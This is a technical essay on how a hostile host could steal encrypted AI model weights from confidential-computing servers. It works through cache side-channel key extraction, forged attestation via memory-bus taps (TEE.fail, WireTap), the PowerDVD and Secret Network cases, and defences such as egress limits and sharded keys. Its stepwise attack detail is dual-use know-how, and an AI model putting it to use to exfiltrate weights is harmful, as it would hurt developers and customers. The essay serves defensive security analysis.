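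Decrypting the reference model on one core takes 43 seconds, longer than the ten seconds Moghimi allowed himself. Several cores would finish sooner, but the key stays the same at every start until the developer changes it, so a thief could combine samples from several starts.

The round keys also help the thief correct errors, as they did in SGAxe. Any complete round key is enough to calculate the others. Each byte of a new round key depends on two earlier bytes, so a thief who knows any two of the three can calculate the third. Van Schaik and colleagues often had several candidates for a byte and kept those that fitted the surrounding bytes.

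A thief can also check whether a complete key is correct. Encryption formats such as AES-GCM store a tag with the ciphertext, a short value calculated from the key and the data. Decryption with a wrong key produces a different tag. Borrello and colleagues used the tag on the sealed attestation key to confirm that they had the right sealing key. A thief who has the encrypted weights can do the same without further access to the enclave. To search candidate keys quickly, he needs one 16-byte block whose content he can predict, and the standard header of a weight file would probably work.

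Moghimi found that an attacker can identify the key even without known data. The attacker treats each candidate as the main key, calculates its round keys and checks whether they appear among the other leaked values. This took about 1,250 trials for AES-128 and 260,000 for AES-256, which is trivial for a single desktop core.

A thief who can test guesses doesn't have to leak the whole key, but each missing byte makes the search 256 times longer. At 403 million keys per second, four missing bytes take up to 10.7 seconds, five take 45 minutes and six take eight days. Eight would take 1,450 years on one processor, or about a year and a half on a thousand. A thief with an ordinary computer therefore needs at least ten of the 16 bytes of an AES-128 key.

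Searching can also repair errors. ÆPIC Leak reads four bytes at a time. If each of a key's four 4-byte pieces had an independent 7.8 percent chance of being wrong, all four would be right 72 percent of the time. Exactly one would be wrong another 24 percent of the time, and the thief could correct it by trying every value for each piece in turn, which takes up to 43 seconds. He would get the exact key about 97 percent of the time, or 88 percent with the faster setting, which has a 16 percent error rate. If he copied the weights instead, he would have no tag to show him which ones were wrong.

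### Catching the key before the program erases it

Careful programs keep a key in memory only briefly. Intel's sealing function, for instance, derives the sealing key, decrypts the data and immediately overwrites the key with zeros, so an attacker who reads that memory afterward won't find the key.

On SGX, the host can extend that moment indefinitely. Van Schaik and colleagues stopped the quoting enclave just after it had calculated the round keys, by removing its access to the code it needed next. They never let it continue, so the code that erases the key never ran. Pausing the enclave also defeats any other protection in its software, because none of that software is running. Chen and colleagues paused the enclave at a similar point. Their attack also needs to run code inside the quoting enclave, which admits only one thread at a time. They got back in by using an SGX feature that lets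 an interrupted thread re-enter the enclave to handle an error.

The host has to know exactly when to stop the enclave, which it can learn by practising. Van Schaik and colleagues first built their own copy of the quoting enclave and followed it with a debugger to learn the order of its functions. They then re-signed Intel's version so that they could debug it, and located the same functions there. This let them attack the genuine enclave without a debugger. If a developer ships a virtual machine image, the host can practise in a similar way by taking the image apart and running copies of it.

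Extracting a key still requires more precise timing than reading memory that stays in place, and timing caused 18 of the 28 failures in the RSA test. Borrello and colleagues estimate that a key stored in an enclave's data page has a 50 percent chance of being in a cache line that ÆPIC Leak can reach. If it isn't, repeated attempts on that page will fail, and the attacker has to catch the key in a register. Chen and colleagues point out that SGX's two root keys never leave the processor's key hardware, so the leak could not expose them.

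The weight key doesn't have that protection, because a program has to use it. It also can't be erased as quickly as a sealing key, because the program needs the round keys until it has decrypted the last part of the file. They are therefore in memory for most of the loading time. The host decides when the service starts and can prepare its attack beforehand. The host might not be able to pause the program as precisely on a confidential virtual machine, since every attack that relied on pausing was carried out on SGX.

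### How to estimate the time

The table compares the measured time with the key size divided by a published leakage rate. The Downfall rows use covert-channel rates for the kind of operation that leaked the key. Moghimi doesn't name the processor for the AES test, so that row uses his highest rate for AES instructions, from the Tiger Lake laptop.

| Key | Size | Rate | Size divided by rate | Measured time |
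|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128, ÆPIC Leak | 16 bytes | 334.8 B/s | 0.05 s | 1.35 s |
| RSA-1024 secret, ÆPIC Leak | 64 bytes | 334.8 B/s | 0.19 s | 81.81 s |
| AES-128, Downfall | 16 bytes | 1,763.57 B/s | 0.009 s | 10 s |
| Sealing key, Downfall on Kaby Lake | 16 bytes | 0.1 B/s | 160 s | 40 s |

The first three thefts took 28, about 430 and about 1,100 times as long as the time calculated by division. The last took a quarter of the calculated time, because the host could replay the same moment in the enclave. The calculated time can therefore be too short or too long, and no fixed factor would correct it.

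A bulk rate describes an attack that is already running and reading one line after another. Extracting a key also takes time to bring the program to the right point and to collect enough samples to tell the key from other data. At the slower ÆPIC setting, reading the 48 accessible bytes of a cache line takes 0.14 seconds, so most of the 1.35 seconds must go on something else. Borrello and colleagues don't break the time down, but stopping the enclave at the right instruction probably accounts for much of it. The RSA secret is four times as long as the AES key but took 60 times as long to extract, and the host had to stop the enclave far more often for it. Moghimi chose to run his attack for ten seconds, and a shorter run might have worked.

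A better estimate starts from a complete extraction that someone has measured:

expected time = time per attempt / success rate + time to search for missing bytes

For the AES key this gives 1.35 / 0.94, or 1.4 seconds. The RSA secret takes 114 seconds and Moghimi's AES-256 key 11.6 seconds. The formula assumes that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and that the next attempt has the same chance of success. This seems right when other programs' data caused the failure, but it would be wrong if the key were in a place the leak can't reach, because then every attempt would fail.

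The number of attempts also matters, because each one may need a restart that the key server can detect. Copying the weights would take about 42 million starts. If an attack on the weight key succeeded as often as the one on the sample enclave, one start would be enough 94 percent of the time and two more than 99 percent of the time, and a key server can't distinguish two starts from ordinary maintenance.

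Often a new attack has a measured byte rate but no measured key extraction. The developer can then calculate how slow the leak would have to be for a key to be safe. Leaking a 16-byte key in a year requires one bit every 2.9 days, and any leak that researchers can measure in a laboratory is faster than that. Whether a new leak can reach the key at all therefore matters more than its speed. The 0.1 bytes per second that Schwarz and colleagues dismissed as negligible would leak 16 bytes in 160 seconds. Even if a real theft took a thousand times as long, it would take less than two days.

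## Trace what each stolen key opens

A host with a working leak can usually extract a key in seconds or minutes, but what it gains depends on which key it gets. The weight key decrypts the model directly. A sealing key helps only if an enclave has stored the weight key on that machine's disk. An attestation key lets the host obtain the weight key from the developer's server.

### The weight key and the file it fits

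A hostile host already has the reference model's 600 GB of ciphertext on its disk when it gets the key. At the speed Asad and Grunseid measured, one core can decrypt it in less than a minute, though a disk that reads 5 GB per second needs two minutes to read it. Nothing crosses the network, so the developer can't detect the theft from network traffic.

An outsider needs the file as well as the key. The outsider might be another customer of the same cloud company, attacking from a virtual machine on the same core, or an intruder with a few hours' access to the host's network. The file is 4,800 gigabits, so moving it takes 80 minutes over an otherwise idle 1 Gbit/s connection.

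| Connection | 167 GB file | 600 GB file | 1.56 TB file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 3.7 hours | 13.3 hours | 35 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 22 minutes | 80 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s | 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 21 minutes |

A transfer at full speed might set off an alarm, but the outsider can spread the copy over 30 days. That takes less than 2 Mbit/s, about as much as one video stream.

An attacker can steal the file and the key from different places. If a developer encrypts its model once and sends the same file to 50 customers, a key stolen from one customer opens every other customer's copy and every backup. The developer could instead encrypt the file with a different key for each customer, so that one customer's key wouldn't decrypt another's file.

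Separate keys do much less against a hostile customer, because all 50 files contain the same weights. Once he has decrypted his own copy, the other 49 keys protect only data that differs between customers, such as an adapter a bank has trained on its own records.

### What a sealing key reaches

A sealing key works on only one machine, and a thief can't use it to calculate another machine's key. Van Schaik and colleagues add in SGAxe that even Intel keeps no record of the secrets its processors use to derive these keys.

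How much a stolen enclave key opens depends on whether it is based on the enclave's code or on the developer's identity. A key based on the code changes with every update to the program, so it opens only what one version stored. A key based on the developer stays the same, so stored data can still be read after an update. CyberLink, the maker of PowerDVD, chose this option for the keys that decrypt film discs. A developer who stored a weight key this way would have to protect every enclave they had ever signed that could open the file, including old versions with known flaws.

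The thief can also change the stored data and reseal it, which is more useful for sabotage than for theft. Van Schaik and colleagues point out that the enclave can't detect the change.

TDX has no sealing function, so a confidential virtual machine on an Intel server won't leave a sealed weight key on the disk. Sealing keys still matter on such a server, because its attestation depends on SGX enclaves that Intel wrote.

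### A forged request to the key server

A host that holds a trusted attestation key can forge everything the key server checks. It copies the measurements from an honest start, adds the random number from the server and the host's own public key, and signs the result. The server finds that everything matches and encrypts the weight key so that the host can read it.

Once the host has the attestation key, the real enclave doesn't have to run. The host needed a leak only once, to get the key, and that leak may have been on a different machine. The server's random number doesn't help, because the host can sign new evidence.

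In 2022, van Schaik and colleagues did this to PowerDVD, as they describe in their SGX.Fail survey. The case is close to that of a model on a customer's machine. Anyone can buy the encrypted film, and CyberLink's server sends the small keys that open it to any machine that passes attestation. The attack went as follows:

1. The team used Foreshadow to extract the attestation keys from an unpatched laptop processor, a Core i7-6820HQ.
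2. They wrote a Python script that did the job of Intel's quoting enclave and signed whatever measurements they chose.
3. They took CyberLink's key-download program out of its enclave and ran it as an ordinary program, while the script signed evidence in the name of the original.
4. CyberLink's server sent the keys.

The team then played an unmodified film disc in VLC, a free video player, on a Linux computer without SGX.

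A server stricter than CyberLink's would have rejected the out-of-date laptop, so a thief who wants a weight key will probably need an attestation key from a fully updated machine. SGAxe obtained one in 2020 through a flaw that Intel later fixed. Two attacks in 2025 obtained such keys by tapping the memory bus, and Intel can't fix that weakness in the same way.

### Attestation keys from the memory bus

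WireTap became public on 30 September 2025 and TEE.fail four weeks later. The table combines details from several accounts. The extraction times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain on this hardware. The news site SecurityWeek also gives 45 minutes for WireTap.

| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
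|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Machines attacked | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon, AMD Zen 5 |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time to extract the key | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Keys taken | SGX attestation key | The Intel key that vouches for SGX and TDX attestation keys; OpenSSL signing keys on AMD |
| Evidence forged | SGX | SGX and TDX |

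Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and recorded the traffic with outdated logic analysers (instruments that log digital signals). Their equipment can follow only one memory channel, but Intel's SGX and TDX need at least eight memory modules, or 16 channels, to switch on. The team therefore worked out which addresses go to which module and changed the operating system to send the data they wanted to the channel they were watching. They also emptied the caches to force the data out to memory and paused the enclave in step with their recordings.

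Both attacks rely on deterministic encryption. To sign a message, the enclave picks a secret one-time number k and multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, it first fills a table with small multiples of the point, then goes through k a few bits at a time, fetching the matching entry for each group. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k takes 64 fetches. The host can't decrypt the entries, but it learns the encrypted form of each one and can recognise it when the enclave fetches it, so the sequence of fetches gives k.

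The private key then follows from the signature's two public parts, r and s:

d = (s·k − z) / r (mod n)

Here d is the private key, z is the hash of the signed message and n is a public constant of the curve. According to Chuang and colleagues, a single signing operation is enough.

On Intel, they took the key from the provisioning certification enclave, an Intel program that certifies the attestation keys of both SGX and TDX. With that key, they could certify their own attestation keys and use them to sign any evidence they chose. Both the machine and the forged evidence had Intel's highest status, UpToDate. According to the forum post, a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements also passed Intel's checks at that level.

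Chuang and colleagues describe taking signing keys from OpenSSL inside an AMD virtual machine, which is different from taking AMD's own attestation key. The security blog Unmitigated Risk overstates this result when it writes that TEE.fail extracts attestation keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's validated set-up uses AMD processors, so the forged Intel evidence doesn't directly apply to it.

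Another attack has broken AMD's attestation, though. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD servers. The researchers used a flaw in how the chip decrypts firmware to run their own code on the secure processor, the small core that guards AMD's keys, and read the seed from which the chip derives its attestation key. The owner of a Milan server could do this without opening the case.

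### Who can attach a tap

The bus attacks need someone to open the server and fit a device between a memory module and the motherboard, and SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* describes soldering it to the module. The attacker also needs control of the operating system. An ordinary cloud customer has neither physical access nor that control. An employee of the cloud company may have both, but would have to get the equipment past guards and cameras and work on a live machine without colleagues noticing. A company that hosts the model in its own server room can take the machine out of the rack for an afternoon.

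Intel and AMD don't promise protection against these physical attacks. Intel acknowledges that the WireTap and Battering RAM methods can be used against SGX attestation keys. Its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected and repeats Intel's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because it also considers these attacks out of scope.

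The position is reasonable for the data centres these processors were designed for, where the operator guards the building and the customer worries about hackers and other tenants. It leaves a gap when the operator is the suspected thief, such as when a developer sends a model to a customer's premises. Intel has also indicated that microcode can't change how the memory encryption works, so Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

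### A GPU report from another computer

A key server for a large model also requires signed evidence from the GPU. Neither bus attack extracted the GPU's own attestation key, but Chuang and colleagues didn't need it because they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

The GPU's report proves only that some genuine NVIDIA GPU signed the server's random number. A program inside the virtual machine makes sure the report comes from the GPU attached to that machine, and the processor's attestation proves that this program is the approved one. A thief who forges the processor's attestation can therefore replace the program and forward the random number to any genuine GPU in the right mode.

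The team tried this on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running programs inside TDX. They ran a notebook server and a language model chat interface without hardware protection, and both still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

For the reference model, a key server might require reports from four GPUs. A thief would need four suitable GPUs just long enough to answer one request, and could probably rent them. He could then decrypt the weights on a machine with no GPU, whereas the thousand-machine copying attack needed about 4,000 GPUs for days or weeks.

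### One master key on every machine

Secret Network, a blockchain for private transactions, has already suffered this kind of theft. Its programs run in SGX enclaves, which all hold the same 32-byte secret, called the consensus seed. The enclaves use the seed to derive the keys that decrypt all transactions. To add a new machine, an existing enclave checks the machine's attestation and sends it the seed, encrypted with the machine's public key. This procedure is nearly the same as NVIDIA's key release, and the seed is as long as an AES-256 weight key.

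Researchers have obtained the seed in three different ways.

In 2022, van Schaik and colleagues used a stolen sealing key to get the seed that decrypts transactions on the Secret Network. They used the HPE server that Intel's service still trusted despite its ÆPIC flaw, which was a machine on the network. Proposing blocks required a deposit of about $35,100, but a machine only had to pass attestation to receive the seed. The enclave sealed the seed to disk, and the team extracted the sealing key with ÆPIC Leak and used it to decrypt the file. To show that the seed worked on the live network, they decrypted one of their own transactions. It could also have decrypted every other user's transactions since the network launched in September 2020.

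In 2025, the WireTap team used a forged attestation to obtain the seed of Secret Network's test network. According to Secret Network, the researchers posed as a genuine enclave and assured the project that they had taken nothing from the live network.

The TEE.fail team could also have forged an attestation, but showed that they didn't need to. They tapped the bus while a Secret enclave was using its own private key and extracted that key, which led them to the master key.

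The third method matters most for AI models because it works even if Intel's attestation is perfectly secure. A host that records the server's message to the enclave and recovers the enclave's one-time private key from the memory bus can read the weight key. Whether the host can recover the private key depends on how the program calculates with it, but the same group also extracted keys from OpenSSL code written to resist timing attacks.

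The 2022 attack also shows how long a sealed key stays exposed. SGX.Fail, the survey's companion website, divides the attack into two phases. In the first, the attacker registers a vulnerable machine and receives the sealed seed. This took no special skill, but the attacker had to do it before Secret Network stopped accepting new machines on 4 October 2022, eight weeks after the flaw became public. The second phase, breaking the seal, takes expertise but no contact with the network, so the attacker can do it years later.

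Secret's developers estimated that 4 percent of the machines registered before that date were potentially vulnerable. Attackers could also have prepared without leaving a trace on the blockchain, and the estimate doesn't count them.

A model's host could wait in the same way. If it has the encrypted weights, a sealed copy of the weight key and a machine it never updates, it lacks only a working attack. Once one appears, the developer can't stop the theft by refusing the machine a new key.

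### How far one stolen key reaches

| Stolen key | What it opens | How far it reaches | What else the thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight key | Every file encrypted with it | All customers who received that file | The ciphertext |
| Sealing key based on the code | What one version of one enclave stored | One machine | The sealed file |
| Sealing key based on the developer | What all the developer's enclaves stored | One machine | The sealed file |
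| Attestation key | Whatever key servers release to that machine | Every developer whose rules accept it | Approved measurements and, for large models, GPU reports |

The attestation key has the widest reach because it isn't tied to one model. A thief who extracts one can pose as a genuine machine running the approved software and get keys from any developer whose server releases them to such machines. If the server accepts every genuine machine running that software, the thief doesn't have to be a customer, but he still needs a copy of the ciphertext.

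Restricting a model to one cloud company doesn't necessarily help. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that the TDX evidence from a Google Cloud virtual machine contains no statement by Google about where the machine is. Its author could start Google's published firmware on a computer at home and get evidence that looks the same. Microsoft's Azure adds its own signature, and so does Amazon's Nitro, a separate system without memory encryption.

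A key server can limit what a stolen key opens by accepting only processors on an approved list. This works against outsiders but does little against a hostile customer, whose machine is on the list because he paid for the service.

A stolen key could do more damage under Intel's older attestation scheme, which had an anonymous mode that hid which processor had signed. In SGAxe, van Schaik and colleagues warn that a single key stolen in this mode could sign for its whole group of millions of processors. Intel didn't recommend the mode by default. In its current scheme the evidence identifies the processor, so a key server can at least see when two requests come from the same one.

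### What revocation can undo

After a key is stolen, the developer can encrypt the weights with a new key and stop releasing the old one. This protects the model only if the thief doesn't already have a copy encrypted with the old key. A host that has had the encrypted file from the start can still decrypt it with the stolen key. Similarly, Secret Network changed its seed in 2025 as a precaution, which protects transactions made after the change, but anyone who had obtained the old seed can still read the earlier ones.

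Replacing a stolen key does less to protect model weights than blockchain transactions. A blockchain produces new data every day, and a new key protects most of what its users will ever write. A model's whole value is in the file that the thief has already opened, so a new key protects only the next version. The film industry has the same problem when it revokes a stolen PowerDVD player key, which can't open future discs but still opens those already in the shops.

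Revoking a stolen attestation key helps if it happens before the thief uses the key. But the defender has to know which key to revoke, and a careful thief leaves few clues. He forges one request, receives the weight key and stops, which looks like an ordinary restart in the server's log.

When an update fixes a flaw, a strict server can reject machines that lack the update. No update prevents a bus tap, so a thief can extract a new key from the updated machine. A thief who has the seed from an AMD Milan chip can also pass version checks. AMD derives the attestation key from the seed and the firmware version, so the thief can calculate the key for the latest firmware without installing it.

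An owner can also reset an SGX machine to its factory state, which gives it a new identity. This is a good remedy for an honest company that has had an intruder, but a hostile host would have no reason to do it.

In Intel's older scheme, each attestation took more work as the number of revoked machines grew. Van Schaik and colleagues calculated in the SGX.Fail survey that an attacker who published the keys of about 720,000 machines in one group could make attestation take an hour for the rest. They estimated that the attack would cost $36 million.

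### Thefts on record

There appears to be no public case of a thief taking a company's model weights through a hardware leak. The successful attacks, such as CacheOut and BarraCUDA, are laboratory demonstrations. Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists HyperTheft as extracting model weights, but HyperTheft produces only substitutes for them.

Researchers have taken other secrets from commercial systems, namely Secret Network's live seed in 2022 and the disc keys from CyberLink's server. They told both companies. To prove they had Secret Network's seed, they signed a message with a key derived from it, then deleted the seed.

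The absence of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened. SGX.Fail says nobody can be certain whether Secret Network had been attacked earlier, and a forged request for a weight key would be just as hard to spot afterwards. There has also been little to steal this way. Before NVIDIA shipped its first confidential GPU, the H100, in 2023, a developer had no practical way to run a very large model under hardware isolation on someone else's machine.

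## Match defences to the two kinds of theft

A developer can't fix flaws in someone else's processor, but it can decide how to encrypt the weights, which machines get the key and how much data may leave its own data centre. Most of these measures hinder only one of the two kinds of theft. The table rates them against a hostile host that already has the encrypted file on its disk. The last column shows what the host would still get from one successful extraction.

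| Defence | Hinders bulk copying? | Hinders key theft? | What one extraction still gives the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on outbound traffic | Only at the developer's own site | No | The whole model |
| Short residence of plaintext in processor memory | Against leaks that catch data in motion | Hardly | The whole model |
| Keys only for patched machines | Yes, once a fix exists | Only against known flaws | The whole model |
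| A different key for each deployment | No | Protects other customers' files | The whole model, from its own file |
| A different key for each shard | Only if the server releases the keys one by one | Only if no enclave holds them all | One shard, or everything |
| Rotation with re-encryption | No | Protects later files | Every file under the old key |
| No sealed key on the host's disk | No | Against thefts after the service ends | The whole model, during a start |
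| Keys only for known machines | Limits the number of machines | Against outsiders | The whole model |
| Physical custody of the server | Against bus attacks | Against bus attacks | The whole model, through a software leak |

### Limits on outbound traffic

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). One of them, described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. The weights are so large that copying them out should create unusual traffic, which security systems can then block. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and expected to lower them until an intruder would find it very hard to get the weights out before someone noticed. To set the limits, its engineers also had to find out where data was leaving its systems, which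 helped them detect other attacks.

The principle holds for any attack over the network. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out. But replies to customers also count towards the limit. For the theft of 600 GB to take a year, the limit would have to be 19 kB per second. At four bytes per token, that is about 4,800 tokens per second, enough for roughly 95 simultaneous replies at 50 tokens per second each. A popular service needs far more. The paper proposes compressing the replies, because text usually compresses better than weights.

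Thieves can also compress the weights they steal. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that weights can be compressed much further than usual if the thief repairs the model afterwards with more training. A developer should therefore calculate the limit from the size of the smallest copy worth stealing.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. Their draft standard is for models that the most capable states might try to steal. It is named after the highest of five security levels that RAND, an American research institute, defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Thiergart and colleagues don't set an exact limit, and they warn that the method fails unless the model is much larger than the output that has to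 leave.

Any such limit lets a key through, since 32 bytes take less than two milliseconds at 19 kB per second. If the encrypted weights exist only behind the same limit, a thief with the key still has to get 600 GB out. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a developer may keep encrypted weights in less secure places than the enclave, such as cloud storage. An intruder could then send out the key and download the weights from storage, so the limit would protect very little. A developer that relies on a limit should keep the encrypted weights behind it as well.

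On a customer's machine, a limit on outbound traffic can't stop the host from stealing the weights. The host has the file on its own disk and decrypts it there, so no stolen data has to cross a network. Bytes that leak through the processor's cache also land in the host's own memory. The developer doesn't control the customer's network connection anyway. Anthropic requires outside partners that run its models to have equivalent security controls, including access approval, audit logs and penetration tests. Its list doesn't mention outbound limits, though it may not be complete. At a cloud company, such a limit could still stop outside intruders.

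### Short residence and patches

Loading the weights quickly doesn't stop a host that can pause the enclave and read its memory at rest. The key server could detect that loading was taking too long, but it would already have sent the key, so the enclave could keep decrypting whenever the host let it run. Fast loading also does little against key theft, because the key has to be in memory for at least part of every start.

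Patches hinder both kinds of theft, though not equally. A key server can set its own minimum patch level and refuse processors that Intel still trusts. For instance, after ÆPIC Leak became public, a developer could have refused the affected processor models at once instead of waiting 112 days for Intel to act, though honest customers would at first have had no patched version to move to.

A strict rule can't help before the flaw is public. At any published rate, one leak can't copy 600 GB in a month of secret access. A month is long enough, though, for 1.9 million attempts at a key if each takes 1.35 seconds, as Borrello and colleagues measured. A fast patch can therefore stop a bulk copy before it finishes, but by then a key thief probably has the key.

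The check has to cover old software too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack called "bring your own vulnerable enclave". The developer finds a flaw in its program and ships a new version, but forgets to remove the old version's measurements from the key server's list. The host then starts the old version, which passes attestation and receives the key, and breaks in through the flaw. The host could then read the weights at the machine's full speed, without a side channel. Removing the old measurements from the list prevents this.

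Kisand and Randmets recommend turning off hyperthreading. In the CacheOut tests, doing so made the leakage rate for data the victim wrote about thirty times lower, so copying 600 GB would take 235 years instead of 7.8. That slowdown makes a bulk copy impractical but does little to protect a key. Moghimi's 40-second theft of a sealing key worked with hyperthreading off.

### One key or five thousand

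Kisand and Randmets call cryptographic keys the most sensitive thing in an enclave and advise developers to plan for their theft. One way to do so is to make each key open less. Suppose a developer sends the reference model to 50 customers with one machine each, and compare two designs:

- In the simple design, the developer encrypts the file once, with a single 16-byte key that never changes.
- In the divided design, it encrypts the file anew for every machine and cuts each copy into 100 shards of 6 GB, each with its own key. That makes 5,000 keys.

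| | Single long-lived key | Per-machine keys, 100 shards |
|---|---|---|
| One stolen weight key opens | 600 GB | 6 GB |
| Customers whose files it opens | 50 | 1 |
| Key bytes in one enclave | 16 | 1,600 |
| Time to extract them all at 1.4 s per key | 1.4 s | 2.4 minutes |
| Time to extract them all at 40 s per key | 40 s | 67 minutes |
| All keys from one enclave open | 600 GB | 600 GB |
| One trusted attestation key obtains | 600 GB | 600 GB |

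In the divided design, a single stolen key decrypts one percent of the model and puts no other customer's file at risk. But the GPUs in a server need all the weights, so the enclave that loads them needs all 100 keys, and a host that can extract one key can extract the rest in the same way. Sharding only lengthens the theft from seconds to minutes, because the 100 keys total 1,600 bytes, 375 million times fewer than the 600 GB of weights. If the program calculates all the keys from one master key, the host needs only that key and sharding adds no delay. A host that has forged its attestation gets all 100 keys from the key server.

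Shards help when the keys are not all in one place at the same time. A developer could spread a model over four servers, each with 25 keys, so that an intruder in one server would get only 150 GB. But a hostile host owns all four servers and can repeat the attack on each.

The server could instead release the keys in sequence, sending the second only after the enclave reports that it has decrypted the first shard and erased the first key. One core decrypts 6 GB in about 0.43 seconds, so each key is in use for only that long. Moghimi sampled a key for ten seconds while the victim kept using it. At 0.43 seconds per start, a host would need 24 starts to observe every key for as long. If the host paused the enclave to gain time, the server would detect the delay and stop sending keys. Sequential release would also hinder bulk copying, because a paused enclave would hold only the shards released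 so far.

This design rests on a calculation and has not been tested, and it has weak points. Extracting 100 keys at ÆPIC Leak's speed would delay the start by 2.4 minutes, which might look like a slow disk. The host could also steal a few keys at each start, claim that the machine had crashed and start again with the same keys. To prevent this, the server would have to count failed starts and replace the file after a few. Forged attestation defeats the scheme completely, because the host can then run its own program, which can falsely report that it has erased every key.

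Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key. They also note that one key can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data, which matters for files this large. AES-GCM, for instance, can encrypt at most about 69 GB in one message, so the reference file must be split into at least nine pieces even if they all share a key.

A developer that prepares a separate copy for each customer can also mark each copy. Brown and colleagues recommend forensic watermarks, small changes to the weights that later identify a stolen model, as cheap and reasonably robust. The watermarks wouldn't hinder either kind of theft, but a customer would know that a leaked copy could be traced to them.

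### Replacing keys and keeping them off the disk

Key rotation does not always change the key that encrypts the weights. Where the developer encrypts this weight key under a second key, rotation often replaces only the second one. The weight key and the encrypted file stay the same, so the same 16 bytes still decrypt every copy, including any on the host's disk.

Real rotation means encrypting the weights with a new key and sending out the new file, which for 50 customers is 30 TB each time. It does little against a current customer, who can keep his old file and the key he stole for it. Changing the key every week also gives him a new key to try to steal each week, and any one of them is enough to decrypt the weights.

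Rotation does help against a host that lost access to the key before it could steal it. Suppose a customer's contract ends in June and he learns of a new flaw in December. He still has the encrypted weights but no longer receives the key. If all 50 customers share one key, he can wait for someone to steal it from any of the other 49, so the developer has to re-encrypt the weights for all of them. If each customer has a separate key, the developer only has to delete his. Separate keys therefore achieve much of what rotation is for, with less work.

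That protection works only if the host's disk holds no sealed copy of the key, since the December flaw could open it. Without a sealed copy, the host needs a working attack during a start that the server has approved. But the machine then can't start when it can't reach the key server, which some customers who want the model on their own premises will dislike.

The location of the key server matters as well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three:

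- A cloud company's own key service is the easiest to use. But anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the release policy and decrypt the weights without attacking an enclave, and the cloud company itself could do the same.
- A server that the developer runs removes that risk, but the developer has to build it securely and check attestation correctly.
- A key server inside the enclave generates the key there and never sends it anywhere.

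For very risky models, they also suggest keeping the key server offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights. This stops a thief who forges a request at night while the server is offline, but a customer can still ask for a restart during working hours.

### Known machines and guarded buildings

Ordinary attestation proves which program is running and on which type of chip. Site-bound attestation also requires the program to run on a particular machine or in a particular place. A developer can record the identity of each processor before delivery and refuse all others. If the developer also records the GPUs, a thief can no longer borrow an attestation from a GPU in another computer, as Chuang and colleagues did in TEE.fail. The developer can tie a key to a place by requiring the signature that some cloud companies add to attestations.

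These checks limit bulk copying because a customer with one approved machine can't run leaks on a thousand servers. They stop key theft by outsiders, but not by a hostile customer, who can sign with a key extracted from his own approved machine.

Measuring the reply time doesn't solve this. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond comes from at most 100 km away, but the computer that forges the reply can be next to the real one.

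To stop bus taps such as Battering RAM and TEE.fail, someone has to guard the server. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that people enter the rooms holding such systems only through interlocking doors, with two authorised people present at all times and an escort for everyone else. They also recommend shielded racks, since electromagnetic emissions can carry secrets. These measures hinder both kinds of theft when the thief has to open the server's case, but do nothing against a leak that software can exploit from elsewhere.

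Defences also have to be strong enough to stop the attacker. RAND's 2024 report lists breaking into specialised security chips among the things skilled states can do, by drilling, dissolving the casing with acid or firing lasers at transistors. It also describes a method that needs less equipment, in which an attacker freezes the memory chips and restarts the computer with special software that reads the keys left in memory. Memory encryption should make this much harder on a confidential virtual machine.

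### Disagreement over outside premises

Published advice differs most on whether a developer should trust an enclave in a building it doesn't control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept running a model on customers' premises, but they class hardware flaws and physical attacks as risks that come with the chip, some of which a developer may consider out of scope. Their main remedy is to install patches promptly, which doesn't protect against a bus tap.

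According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND recommends confidential computing for models at its two highest security levels, provided that the enclave resists physical attack and the key is created and kept inside it. Intel and AMD exclude bus taps from the attacks they defend against, so their current processors don't seem to meet the first condition in a building the developer doesn't control.

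The second condition could even make things worse there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a key server in an enclave that never shuts down and keeps the key in its protected memory. In a guarded data centre, this design removes an outside server that someone could attack. On a hostile host with a leak, the key would be exposed all day instead of only while the weights load.

Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights out of such places. Their draft confines systems with direct access to the weights to isolated network zones, each inside a single hardened building. They also find today's GPUs inadequate, because Blackwell relies on the main processor's enclave to isolate its memory. They want chips that store their own keys out of the host's reach and decrypt the weights only on the chip.

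Such a chip would be the strongest defence against the leaks measured so far. The main processor would handle only ciphertext it couldn't read, so a leak there would expose neither the weights nor the key. A thief would have to exploit a flaw in the GPU or obtain the GPU's identity key. Thiergart and colleagues cite a research design, Ascend-CC, that also keeps the main processor from reading the data, but they warn that new hardware security features take years to develop.

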